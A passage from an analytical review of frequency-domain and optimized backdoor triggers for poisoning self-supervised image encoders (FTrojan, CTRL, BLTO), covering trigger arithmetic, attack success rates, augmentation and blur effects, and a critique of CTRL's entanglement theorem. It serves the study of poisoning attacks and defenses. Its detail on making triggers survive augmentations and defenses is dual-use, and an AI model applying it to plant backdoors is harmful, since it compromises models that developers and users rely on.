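with $c(0) = \sqrt{1/32}$ and $c(u) = \sqrt{2/32} = 1/4$ for every other $u$. The inverse transform multiplies each wave by its coefficient and adds up the results. These values of $c$ make the transform orthonormal, which means that the squares of the coefficients have the same sum as the squares of the pixel values. Raising one coefficient by 50 therefore changes the pixels by amounts whose squares add up to 2,500, and over 1,024 pixels that is a typical change of about 1.6 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

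### From FTrojan to CTRL

CTRL adapts FTrojan, a trigger from supervised learning that Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*. FTrojan converts a picture from red, green and blue to one channel of brightness and two of color, because people notice small changes less in color than in brightness. It then divides the color channels into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and raises two frequency coefficients in each block. One is at the middle frequency (15, 15), where the waves repeat about every 4.3 pixels along each axis. The other is at (31, 31), the highest frequency a block can hold, where neighboring pixels nearly alternate. The researchers used both because smoothing filters can erase the high frequency and the middle one is easier to see.

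With 5% of the training images poisoned, FTrojan reached an ASR of 99.97% on CIFAR-10 and more than 99% on four other datasets. Placing the trigger in either frequency alone worked about as well as using both. On CIFAR-10, poisoning even 0.1% of the images gave a high ASR. These experiments all used supervised learning, where the labels tie the trigger to the target class.

Li and colleagues, including two of FTrojan's designers, used a frequency trigger to poison unlabeled data in an attack called CTRL. CTRL converts a picture to YCbCr, a color space with a brightness channel (Y) and two color channels (Cb and Cr), and applies the DCT to the color channels only. It raises the coefficients at frequencies 15 and 31, applies the inverse transform, and converts the picture back to red, green and blue. The poisons are ordinary pictures of the target class with this pattern added. By default,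 the increase is 50 in the poisons and 100 in the pictures shown to the finished classifier.

If 15 and 31 stand for (15, 15) and (31, 31), as in FTrojan, raising one coefficient by $m$ changes the color channel at pixel $(i,j)$ by

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{m}{16}\cos\!\Big[\frac{(i+\tfrac12)\pi u}{32}\Big]\cos\!\Big[\frac{(j+\tfrac12)\pi u}{32}\Big], \qquad u = 15 \text{ or } 31.$$

Neither cosine can exceed 1, so for $m = 50$ each wave changes a color channel by at most about 3.1 levels. The two waves peak at different pixels, so together they change it by at most about 5.3 levels. Converting back to red, green and blue enlarges the change somewhat. Under the standard conversion, raising both color channels by 3.1 levels raises red by about 4.4 levels and blue by about 5.5, lowers green by about 3.3, and leaves the brightness the same.

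This arithmetic assumes an orthonormal DCT. Li and colleagues don't state the normalization in their paper or in the instructions published with their code, which list color channels 1 and 2, positions 15 and 31, a window of 32 pixels and a magnitude of 100. FTrojan's measured image quality provides an indirect check. With an orthonormal transform, FTrojan's setting of 30 for small images should produce a PSNR of about 42 dB, and Wang and colleagues measured 40.9 dB. Without the normalizing factors, the same setting would change a color channel by about a tenth of a level, and rounding to whole numbers would erase most of that. FTrojan's transform was therefore very probably orthonormal, and CTRL's probably is too, since it uses the same two frequencies and window size.

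### CTRL's results

Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of each dataset and trained the encoders with random crops, mirroring, color jitter and grayscale.

| Dataset | Measure | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ASR | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| | Clean accuracy | 80.5% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ASR | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| | Clean accuracy | 47.6% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | ASR | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
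| | Clean accuracy | 42.2% | 45.9% | 40.2% |

The ASR is higher than that of the visible patch in all nine cases, and clean accuracy stays within about 1.5 points of that of encoders without a backdoor. The "≥ 99%" in the paper's abstract was measured on CIFAR-10 with a test-time trigger five times as strong as the one in the poisoned images. Labels still help the attacker. When Li and colleagues used the same kind of trigger at the same poisoning rate against a supervised CIFAR-10 classifier, the ASR reached 100% after 20 passes through the data.

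On ImageNet-100, 60% to 80% of triggered images are not classified as the target class. The SSL method also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. SimCLR is the most vulnerable of the three methods on CIFAR-10 and the least vulnerable on ImageNet-100. Li and colleagues don't explain this reversal, and some of it may be noise.

Another of their experiments suggests that the noise is large. They compared choosing which pictures of the target class to poison at random, by closeness to the center of the class in an encoder's embeddings, or by spreading the choices over clusters of embeddings. On CIFAR-100, the ASR was 68.8%, 78.1% and 54.6% respectively with SimCLR, and 83.9%, 78.6% and 53.9% with SimSiam. But poisoning 1% of CIFAR-100 means poisoning every picture in the target class. If the runs used 1%, all three rules selected the same pictures, and chance alone moved the ASR by as much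 as 30 points. On CIFAR-10, where a class has 5,000 pictures, the rules select different ones, and random choice gave 85.3% with SimCLR, against 57.1% and 31.2% for the other two. Given the spread on CIFAR-100, that gap is weak evidence that random choice is better.

On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, increasing the poisoning rate from 0.1% (50 poisons) to 1% raised the ASR by 61.2 points, from about 24%. At 0.5%, the ASR was close to 50%. Li and colleagues describe 0.5% as 100 pictures out of 50,000, but it is 250, so either the rate or the count is wrong. On CIFAR-100, a rate of 0.1% gave an ASR of 12%, well above the chance level of 1%. Clean accuracy hardly changed between rates of 0.1% and 1%, so a developer couldn't use it to tell whether the dataset held 50 poisons or 500. Longer pretraining didn't remove the backdoor. Extending it from 600 to 1,000 passes on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR raised clean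 accuracy from 80.5% to 83.9%, and the ASR stayed above 75%.

### Lower frequencies

Yue, Lv and colleagues (2022) tried a frequency trigger on SSL a few months before CTRL, in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*. They criticized FTrojan's fixed pattern and chose their frequencies by analyzing the target class. Their algorithm passes the pictures through a smoothing filter and keeps the 50 frequencies that the filter changes least. From these it selects the few whose coefficients vary most from picture to picture. It then sets each of those coefficients to a fixed value, whereas CTRL adds a fixed amount. If the fixed value is 70, a coefficient of 20 rises by 50 and a coefficient of 90 falls by 20, so the pattern of pixel changes differs between pictures.

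For the automobile class of CIFAR-10, the algorithm chose frequencies (1, 10), (1, 9) and (0, 10). These waves repeat about every 6 or 7 pixels in one direction and barely vary in the other, so they look like broad stripes. Yue and colleagues altered all three channels, including brightness, so their trigger remains when a view is converted to grayscale, whereas CTRL's disappears. Their changes to the image are much larger than FTrojan's, with a PSNR of 24.1 dB.

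They poisoned CIFAR-10, pretrained encoders with SimCLR and MoCo v2, and trained classifiers for three datasets.

| Classifier's dataset | ASR with SimCLR | ASR with MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 91.6% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| STL-10 | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Yue and colleagues' six self-supervised results appear to come from poisoning alone. They write that the attacker has no control over training, and they pretrained with the default settings of public SimCLR and MoCo v2 code. Sun and colleagues nevertheless list this attack alongside BadEncoder as one that tampers with the encoder. The rest of Yue and colleagues' attack results come from supervised learning with correctly labeled poisons.

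There are two reasons not to rank these numbers above CTRL's. First, Yue and colleagues don't give the poisoning rate for their SSL experiments in either the 2022 version or the conference version, *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain* (2023). Poisoning the whole target class would mean poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10, ten times CTRL's rate. Second, they identified each classifier's target label only after activating the trigger, which is why they call the SSL attack untargeted. On traffic signs, triggered images were classified as "speed limit 30" with the SimCLR encoder and "speed limit 100" with the MoCo v2 encoder, and an attacker could not have picked either sign in advance.

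On STL-10, whose classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10, the classifier labeled triggered images as cars, the class the attacker had poisoned. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when the classifier's dataset lacked the poisoned class. When that class was trucks, the classifier tended to label triggered images as buses, pickup trucks or trains.

### What cropping and resizing do to a wave

Li and colleagues attribute CTRL's success to its trigger repeating across the whole image, so that augmentation cannot easily remove it. Every crop contains part of the pattern, but cropping does not preserve the coefficient that the attacker changed at a particular frequency.

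The training code scales each crop back up to full size, which stretches the waves. Enlarging a square crop from $w$ to 32 pixels wide multiplies each wavelength by $32/w$ and each frequency index by $w/32$. In a 23-pixel crop, the wave at index 15 moves to about 10.8 and the wave at index 31 to about 22.3. The smallest crops in Li and colleagues' setup cover a fifth of the picture and, at about 14 pixels wide, move the two waves to about 6.7 and 13.9. Over many views, the middle-frequency wave appears anywhere from 6.7 to 15 and the high-frequency wave anywhere from 13.9 to 31. A crop that isn't square stretches the pattern by different factors in the two directions.

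Cropping and mirroring can also change the sign of the coefficient. A crop that starts two pixels further along begins almost half a wave later in the middle-frequency pattern, so peaks and troughs nearly swap positions. Mirroring reverses the sign exactly, because 15 and 31 are both odd and a cosine wave with an odd index has opposite values at mirrored positions. The mirrored trigger therefore lowers the color channels where the original raised them. If the code randomly mirrors half of all views, half of the pairs contain one view with the trigger and one with its negative, even before cropping.

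Enlarging an image also weakens the finer wave. New pixels are usually averages of their neighbors, and the finer wave nearly alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, so those averages are close to zero. With linear interpolation, the (15, 15) wave keeps about 69% of its strength at its stretched frequency, while the (31, 31) wave keeps about 19%. Based on this arithmetic, most of the lasting signal in CTRL probably comes from the middle frequency, but Li and colleagues did not test the two frequencies separately in SSL.

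Two views of a poison thus share a fine, regular color texture, though its spacing and sign vary. Convolutional networks detect local patterns anywhere in a picture, so this texture may be enough for an encoder to match the views. CTRL's ASR shows that it often is, at least on small pictures. CTRL may beat the patch because its trigger survives cropping, but the two triggers also differ in color, strength and area, which could explain the gap instead. Training encoders on both kinds of poison without cropping would separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues report no such run.

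All this applies to small pictures, whose crops the training code only enlarges. The code often has to shrink crops of photographs from the web. If it reduces a 448-pixel crop to 224 pixels, a wave that repeated every 4.3 pixels now repeats every 2.1, and one that repeated every 2.1 pixels is too fine for the smaller picture to represent. An attacker who posts full-size photographs and doesn't know the training resolution would need coarser waves, which are easier to see.

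CTRL resists noise better than its faintness suggests. Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training pictures and found that the ASR stayed high up to a noise level of 16/255, several times the size of the trigger's change at a typical pixel. At 25/255, the ASR fell to 16%, and clean accuracy dropped by 2.1 points. The trigger tolerates so much noise because its change is large in the DCT coefficients it uses. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 16 in red, green and blue gives each color-channel coefficient a random error of about 10, while the trigger adds 50 to the coefficients it uses. At a noise level of 25, the error is about 16, so the trigger still stands out in a single coefficient, but less clearly.

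### Blur

Noise is added to a wave, but blur removes it, and blur removes fine waves first. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and its width $\sigma$ is measured in pixels. On a 32 × 32 picture it multiplies the coefficient at $(u,v)$ by about

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\sigma^2\pi^2(u^2+v^2)}{2\cdot 32^2}\Big).$$

| Frequency | Attack that uses it | Left after blur with σ = 0.5 | Left after blur with σ = 1 |
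|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | Yue and colleagues | 89% | 62% |
| (15, 15) | FTrojan, CTRL | 58% | 11% |
| (31, 31) | FTrojan, CTRL | 10% | less than 0.1% |

Experiments in supervised learning fit this pattern. Yue and colleagues applied a Gaussian filter to test pictures before classifying them. FTrojan's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.9% to 5.4%, and that of a high-frequency version of their own trigger fell from 97.2% to 4.3%. With the lower frequencies that their algorithm selects, the trigger's ASR fell only from 95.6% to 86.1%. The filter was too strong to be a practical defense, since it also cut accuracy on clean pictures from 90.6% to 57.3%.

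Blur has less of a downside during pretraining. It improved ImageNet accuracy in SimCLR's original experiments, so a developer may well include it. Li and colleagues left blur out of their augmentations, and Sun and colleagues did the same in their standard tests to match CTRL's setup. In a separate test with blur, Sun and colleagues compared CTRL with their own optimized attack, BLTO (bi-level trigger optimization), using SimSiam on ImageNet-100 with the nautilus as the target class.

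| Attack | ASR without blur | ASR with blur | Clean accuracy without blur | Clean accuracy with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 35.62% | 1.04% | 73.68% | 71.04% |
| BLTO | 98.58% | 99.13% | 74.01% | 72.98% |

In the same setup without blur, an encoder with no backdoor assigned 1.03% of triggered pictures to the nautilus class, so blur removed CTRL's effect entirely. Blur also lowered clean accuracy by between one and three points.

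The loss of the waves may not fully explain such a collapse. Enlarging a crop before blurring it lengthens the trigger's waves, which helps them survive somewhat. Training code usually blurs only some of the views. If it blurs half of them, a quarter of the poisoned pairs still consist of two sharp views, and the encoder should still learn something about the trigger from those pairs. The clean pictures may account for the rest of the collapse. When the code blurs only one view of a clean picture, the encoder lowers its loss by ignoring fine texture, and CTRL's trigger is fine texture. Blur would then reduce both the trigger's survival and its distinctness, as the previous section used those terms. Sun and colleagues didn't separate the two effects.

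The test favors BLTO because Sun and colleagues optimized its trigger with Gaussian blur among the augmentations. CTRL uses hand-chosen frequencies, and no step in its method accounts for blur. The comparison shows that CTRL depends on the developer not blurring images, but it doesn't test BLTO against an augmentation left out of its optimization. It also covers only one target class and one SSL method.

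Blur doesn't necessarily defeat frequency triggers. MoCo v2 added blur to the original MoCo recipe, and Yue and colleagues used the default augmentations in their MoCo v2 code. If those defaults included blur, their 91.6% result on CIFAR-10 shows that a frequency trigger can survive it during pretraining, although their stripes were broad and the number of poisoned images is unknown. Testing the same stripes at a 1% poisoning rate, with and without blur, would show whether the trigger survives.

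Newer hard-to-see triggers for SSL don't rely on hand-picked frequencies. BLTO (Sun et al., 2024) and INACTIVE (Zhang et al., CVPR 2025) both use a trained network to compute how to change each image.

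## How a trigger becomes tied to a class without labels

A trigger that survives augmentation gives the encoder something to match between the two views of a poisoned Rottweiler image. For the attack to succeed, the encoder must also embed an image of a tabby cat with the same trigger among clean Rottweilers, although training included no triggered cats and no label linking the trigger to the breed. Li and colleagues, who designed CTRL, call this overlap between the embeddings of triggered images and target-class images entanglement, and argue that ordinary training on the poisoned images produces it.

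### One label, two clusters

An attacker can backdoor a supervised classifier without entanglement, because the classifier's last layer can give the same label to two distant regions of the embedding space. Li and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a supervised CIFAR-10 classifier on which CTRL's trigger had reached an ASR of 100%. They used t-SNE, which maps embeddings to a plane and tries to keep neighbors together. The triggered images formed a cluster well apart from the clean images with the same label. In the same kind of plot for a SimCLR encoder, the two groups overlapped. Since t-SNE distorts the distances between clusters, the plots can only suggest a difference.

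Zhang and colleagues and *DSBA* (2026), which introduces another attack with a computed trigger, use "entanglement" differently. They mean that triggered images resemble ordinary augmented ones, which harms an attack, whereas overlap with the target class helps it.

### CTRL's argument, premise by premise

Li and colleagues begin with a simplified model of what the encoder does to a poison. If $x$ is a clean Rottweiler, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the poisoned picture, they assume that the embedding is a mixture:

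$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the embedding. Li and colleagues say this relation holds approximately for encoders with "linear mixability" and cite mixup, which trains networks on blends of two pictures, but SimCLR doesn't train on such blends. It's also unclear what $f(r)$ means for CTRL, because its trigger alone is a faint ripple and not a picture of anything.

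Training pulls together two views of the poison, $x_*$ and $x_*^+$. Writing both as mixtures and multiplying out gives

$$f(x_*)\cdot f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2\, s_{\text{dog, dog}} + \alpha^2\, s_{\text{trigger, trigger}} + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{dog, trigger}}$$

Each $s$ is the dot-product similarity between the contents of the two views. The last $s$ averages the two ways of pairing the dog in one view with the trigger in the other. The three weights add up to 1, so the total can approach 1 only if all the similarities do, including the one between dog and trigger. Li and colleagues conclude that matching the two views of a poisoned image also draws the trigger toward the class.

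The theorem that formalizes this assumes alignment and uniformity. Alignment means that two views of any picture have a similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, and that the trigger's embedding doesn't change at all under augmentation. Here $\epsilon$ is the alignment error, not the limit on pixel changes, which usually has the same symbol. In high dimensions, uniformity makes the embeddings of two different pictures nearly always close to perpendicular.

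Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The two views of the poison must then have a similarity of at least 0.9. The dog-with-dog and trigger-with-trigger terms can contribute at most 0.25 each, which leaves 0.4 for the dog-with-trigger term. That term has a maximum of 0.5, so dog and trigger must have a similarity of at least 0.8. In general,

$$f(x)^{\mathsf T}f(r) \ge 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

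Now add the trigger to a cat, $\tilde{x}$. Its embedding is also a mixture, $(1-\alpha)f(\tilde{x}) + \alpha f(r)$. By uniformity, the cat's part has an average similarity of about zero to a clean Rottweiler, so only the trigger's part counts. Multiplying the inequality above by $\alpha$ gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\tilde{x}_*)^{\mathsf T}f(x)\big] \ge \alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

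The values below are for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

| Trigger's share α | Least similarity of trigger and Rottweiler | Least average similarity of triggered cat and Rottweiler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.78 (peak) | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Li and colleagues interpret the rise and fall as a property of entanglement itself. They say a weak trigger contributes too little and an overly strong one overwhelms the image. But the theorem gives only a lower bound, and the true similarity could keep rising while that bound falls. Above $\alpha \approx 0.95$ the bound is negative, so it guarantees very little.

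### The length of a mixture

The proof also depends on the length of the mixed embedding, which Li and colleagues don't discuss. The calculations that follow are not in their paper. If dog and trigger have unit-length embeddings with similarity $c$, the squared length of the mixture is

$$L^2 = 1 - 2\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-c).$$

When the dog and trigger vectors are perpendicular and have equal shares, $L^2$ is only 0.5. Two identical copies of this mixture have a dot product of 0.5, so a poison whose views agree perfectly would still fail the requirement of 0.9. Meeting it requires $L^2$ to be at least 0.9, which with equal shares means $c \ge 0.8$, the same figure as in the worked example. The two conditions match exactly for every $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, since rearranging $L^2 \ge 1-\epsilon$ gives the theorem's inequality for dog and trigger. A mixture of two unit vectors has a length near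 1 only when the vectors nearly coincide, unless one of them has almost all the weight. The proof therefore comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it requires near-perfect similarity without rescaling the mixture.

SimCLR's loss does rescale, because cosine similarity divides by the lengths. Suppose two views of the clean dog have similarity $1-\delta$, and each has similarity $c$ with an unchanging trigger. The cosine similarity of the poison's two views is then

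$$1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\delta}{L^2}.$$

If $\delta = 0$, the match is 1 for any $c$, so the encoder can match the views of a poisoned image perfectly even when the trigger points in a direction unrelated to Rottweilers. If $\delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, raising $c$ from 0 to 0.8 improves the match only from 0.950 to 0.972, so the pull toward the class is weak. Raising the trigger's share $\alpha$ to 0.9 while keeping $c$ at 0 improves the match to 0.999, more than moving the trigger toward the dog does.

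The pull is much stronger when the two views contain the trigger in different proportions. Sun and colleagues mention in a footnote that one view may show the trigger and the other the target's physical features. If the trigger's share is 0.2 in one view and 0.8 in the other, and everything else is perfectly aligned, the match is 0.47 when $c = 0$ and 0.92 when $c = 0.8$. Such pairs can occur even with CTRL, whose waves are in every crop, because one crop may show mostly the dog's head and another only grass, which leaves the waves as the main feature.

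On this account, a trigger has to appear in both views often enough for the encoder to represent it, and its share of the view has to vary enough between them to link it with the dog. If the trigger appeared in only one view of every poison, the encoder could match the views by ignoring it, which would explain why Saha and colleagues' patch almost stopped working when it was restricted to one view. Chen, Gui and colleagues describe the co-occurrence of trigger and target in ordinary poisons as "fragile". Their composite poisons deliberately make the shares as unequal as possible by putting the triggered picture and the Rottweiler in separate crops. No experiment has yet measured how much of the link between trigger and class comes from pairs of views with unequal shares.

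The theorem has another problem that rescaling does not fix. If the trigger has a similarity of 0.8 with every poisoned Rottweiler, the average of those Rottweilers' embeddings must have a length of at least 0.8, and their average similarity to one another must be at least 0.64. This conflicts with the uniformity assumption, which makes any two different pictures nearly perpendicular. Assuming only that pictures of different classes are perpendicular repairs the argument and is closer to what a useful encoder produces. But it also exempts the poisoned images from the force that spreads images apart, and Sun and colleagues question how strong that force is.

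### Measuring the overlap

Li and colleagues tested their account with a quantity they call the entanglement ratio. They took 800 clean CIFAR-10 images per class and made ten augmented views of each, 80,000 views in all. They then added the trigger to 1,000 other images from all ten classes and found the 100 nearest neighbors of each among the views. The entanglement ratio is the share of those neighbors that belong to the target class:

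$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{1}{100}\,\mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[\text{number of target-class views among the 100 nearest to } f(x_*)\big]$$

They repeated this for a range of trigger magnitudes, using the same magnitude in the poisons and the test images. The ratio rose to 100% and then fell to zero, and the ASR followed a similar curve but fell somewhat later. Li and colleagues attribute the delay to the classifier's boundary, because triggered images can move away from the target class before they cross into another class's region. They also report that the ratio begins at zero, which can't be quite right. With no trigger, it should be near 10%, because a tenth of the 1,000 images should already belong to the target class.

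The agreement between the two curves is weaker evidence than it looks. Letting an image's nearest neighbors vote on its label is a way of classifying it, so the entanglement ratio is close to an ASR under another classifier, and the two would probably move together whatever caused the overlap. The decline is more informative because in supervised learning, the ASR climbed to about 100% as the trigger grew stronger and stayed there, as one would expect if the classifier only had to detect the trigger.

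Both the theorem and the weaker account with rescaled embeddings predict a decline. If the trigger dominates both views of every poison, the encoder can match them by the trigger alone, so training does little to link the trigger with the dog. The two accounts differ when the trigger is made stronger only at test time. In the rescaled model, once training has tied the trigger to the class, a stronger trigger brings a cat closer to the Rottweilers. Li and colleagues kept the trigger's magnitude at 50 in the poisons and raised it from 50 to 250 in the test images. The ASR on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR rose from 36% to 99%. They saw no decline, although a trigger stronger than 250 might have produced one. The 36% figure is uncertain, because another of their tests with both magnitudes at 50 gave 67.3%.

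Entanglement would also explain why CTRL's ASR rose as Li and colleagues gave the classifier more labeled images, all of them clean. More examples help the classifier find the region that the target class occupies, and if triggered images lie in that region, the classifier also assigns them to the target class more reliably.

### The picture and the trigger together

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang et al., 2023), which shares five of CTRL's seven authors, compared supervised and self-supervised models poisoned with patches, frequency triggers and computed triggers. It reversed the entanglement ratio by counting how many of the nearest neighbors of clean target-class images were poisoned. In supervised models, poisoned images were about as rare among these neighbors as images of any unrelated class. They were much more common in the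 self-supervised encoders, and for MoCo on CIFAR-100 they made up about 31% of the neighbors, the same share as clean images of the target class.

This version of the test has a weakness that the earlier one avoided. The attack makes its poisons from target-class images, so if the researchers measured those poisons, they showed only that Rottweilers with a trigger lie near Rottweilers without one. This differs from supervised learning, where the trigger moves even these images away from the clean ones, but it doesn't show where a cat image with the trigger would lie. The stated sample sizes, 800 images per class and 1,000 more from the target class, are also impossible for CIFAR-100, which has 600 images per class.

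Comparing supervised and self-supervised training gives better evidence of how models learn the trigger. In supervised models, the loss on poisons with the frequency trigger dropped almost to zero in the first few passes through the data, long before the loss on clean images. With SSL, both fell at about the same pace. Li and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between an image's embeddings with and without the trigger, which measures how much of the original picture the triggered embedding retains. As the trigger grew stronger in supervised models, the mutual information quickly fell to its minimum while the ASR stayed near 100%, so the classifier could discard the picture and keep only the trigger. In the self-supervised encoders, it declined gradually, and the ASR peaked while the embedding still retained some of the picture. Without labels, the encoder can connect the trigger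 to other dogs only through the dog in the poisoned image.

The table shows that ASR also rises and then falls as square patches get wider. The smallest patch has an ASR of about 10%, which is chance level, so the dataset must have ten classes.

| Width of patch in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
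| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

On a 32 × 32 image, a patch 20 pixels wide hides 39% of the picture, so part of the decline may come from covering the dog. But a patch 10 pixels wide hides only about 10%, and it still reduced the ASR with SimCLR from 57.0% to almost nothing. A result of 0% is well below chance. If the test images included the target class, as they did in CTRL's experiments, the patch caused even images of that class to be misclassified. The trigger had apparently formed its own region, as in supervised learning, but without a label to connect it to the class.

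Li and colleagues then cut a SimCLR encoder short at several depths and trained a classifier on the output of the remaining layers. From the shallowest cut to the deepest, accuracy on clean images rose from 64.5% to 72.1% to 83.1%, while the ASR rose from 15.2% to 54.2% to 86.4%. The link between the wave and the class appears mostly in later layers, where the network also becomes better at recognizing objects, even though early layers respond to simple textures and could in principle detect a regular wave.

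### Whether uniformity loosens the tie

CTRL's theorem uses uniformity only to separate cats from Rottweilers. Sun and colleagues object that uniformity also separates the poisons from one another. A contrastive loss treats two poisoned Rottweilers as different images and pushes them apart, but the attack depends on their staying together near the class. Ting Wang co-wrote Sun and colleagues' paper and both papers by Li and colleagues, so the groups partly overlap, but the objection still carries some weight.

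How hard SimCLR pushes poisoned images apart depends on its temperature $\tau$. The loss weights each negative by $e^{\mathrm{sim}/\tau}$, so a low temperature concentrates the push on an image's closest neighbors. With a batch of 512 and 1% poisoning, a poisoned view has 1,022 negatives, about 10 of which are views of other poisons. If poisons have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and zero to everything else, the other poisons account for about 5% of the push at $\tau = 0.5$, the setting in CTRL's experiments, and about 35% at $\tau = 0.2$, which Sun and colleagues used to track these attacks during training.

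For that experiment, Sun and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with the patch, CTRL or their own optimized trigger, BLTO, and trained SimCLR for 800 passes with trucks as the target. After each pass they computed a normalized similarity:

$$S_N = \frac{\cos(C_{\text{trigger}},\, C_{\text{target}})}{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos(C_{\text{trigger}},\, C_k)}$$

Here $C_{\text{trigger}}$ is the average embedding of the triggered images and $C_k$ that of clean class $k$. A value of 1 means the triggered images are no closer to trucks than to the average class. BLTO reached a high value during training, while the patch and CTRL never did, and the ASRs ranked in the same order. However, the measure is unstable. If the triggered images are similar to some classes and opposed to others, the denominator can approach zero and make the ratio very large.

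Sun and colleagues also tracked Wang and Isola's two losses on the poisons alone. BLTO's poisons had a lower alignment loss than those of the other attacks and a clearly higher uniformity loss, so their views matched better and the poisons stayed closer together. Results were similar for BYOL and SimSiam. Sun and colleagues interpret the low alignment loss as a stronger link between trigger and target, but it measures only how well two views of the same poison match, and the rescaled calculation shows that they can match perfectly while the trigger is unrelated to the class. The high uniformity loss fits the objection better, but BLTO's training moves triggered images toward the target, so their closeness may result from the attack's success rather than cause it.

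A more direct test would vary the strength of the push while keeping the trigger fixed. Sun and colleagues did this by changing SimCLR's temperature, but the contents of two tables in their appendix appear to be swapped. As printed, BLTO's ASR rises from 10% to 82% as the temperature increases, and a MoCo encoder without a backdoor has an implausible ASR of 91%. With the contents exchanged, BLTO's ASR is 90.9%, 91.3%, 95.5% and 96.8% at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the value at the default temperature of 0.2 matches the paper's main result exactly. This rise fits the objection, but it is small, and Sun and colleagues designed BLTO's trigger to withstand uniformity. They report no such test for CTRL or the patch.

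Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of only 32.2% for CTRL on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, where CTRL's designers had measured 85.3%. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to their more accurate encoders. Temperature might contribute, but it can't be the main reason, because CTRL's ASR also fell from 61.9% to 23.9% with BYOL, which has no temperature and no negatives. Their other results don't suggest that negatives in particular weaken CTRL either, since SimCLR was the most resistant of the three SSL methods they tested on CIFAR-100 but the least resistant on ImageNet-100.

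One measurement from the 2023 comparison suggests that the push toward uniformity doesn't always scatter triggered images. Li and colleagues computed average distances between embeddings in a SimCLR encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10, rescaled so that the smallest was 0. The distance among triggered images was the smallest, while every clean class scored 0.56 or more. Entanglement in this encoder therefore looked more like a tight cluster of triggered images close to the target class than an even mixture of triggered and clean images. Uniformity may still have weakened the trigger's tie to the class, but it didn't scatter the cluster.

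Chen, Gui and colleagues raise a different doubt about BLTO's high similarity. They found that BLTO's trigger achieves an ASR of 80% to 90% on CIFAR-10 even with encoders trained without poisons, because the trigger contains strong features of the target class. Sun and colleagues list an ASR of about 10% for clean encoders but don't say which trigger they applied. If Chen, Gui and colleagues are right, much of the similarity in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment may have existed without the poisons.

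## Triggers optimized against a surrogate encoder

Li and colleagues chose CTRL's frequencies by hand, and adding blur to the augmentations defeated the attack. BLTO, by Sun and colleagues, optimizes its trigger instead. The attacker trains a surrogate encoder as a stand-in for the victim's and adjusts the trigger until the surrogate embeds triggered images near images of the target class. The surrogate must also train on the poisoned images, as the victim's encoder will, so every change to the trigger changes the surrogate it is optimized against. This is a bi-level optimization problem, in which one optimization is nested inside another.

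### One optimization inside another

Suppose two bakers have shops on the same street. When the first charges $p$ a loaf and her rival charges $q$, she sells $6 - p + q$ loaves an hour and, ignoring costs, earns $p(6 - p + q)$. The rival's sales follow the same rule with the prices swapped, and he always responds with the price that earns him the most, $q = (6+p)/2$. She has to predict his response to find her best price, so her choice of $p$ is the outer problem and his choice of $q$ is the inner problem.

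If she puts his answer into her earnings, they become $p(9 - p/2)$, and her best price is 9. He then charges 7.50, and she earns 40.50 an hour. If the bakers instead take turns, each choosing the best price while treating the other's current price as fixed, they settle at 6 each, and she earns 36. Taking turns is simpler, but she then ignores that he would raise his price if she raised hers.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker chooses the trigger, and the victim then trains an encoder to minimize the loss on the poisoned data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, describes backdoor poisoning this way when the attacker optimizes the poisons rather than using a fixed pattern. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) formulates its attack on SSL the same way but does not solve the problem directly, which would require knowing how each poison changes the trained encoder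 without knowing the clean pretraining data or the loss function. Instead, it joins pairs of images into single images and relies on random crops to bring their embeddings together. Sun and colleagues kept the optimization but used a surrogate encoder in place of the victim's unknown one.

### BLTO's objective

BLTO looks for the trigger that solves

$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;t_1,t_2\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[S\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\; f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_b}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(x;\theta')$$

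| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{D}$, $x$ | A clean dataset that the attacker holds, and a picture drawn from it |
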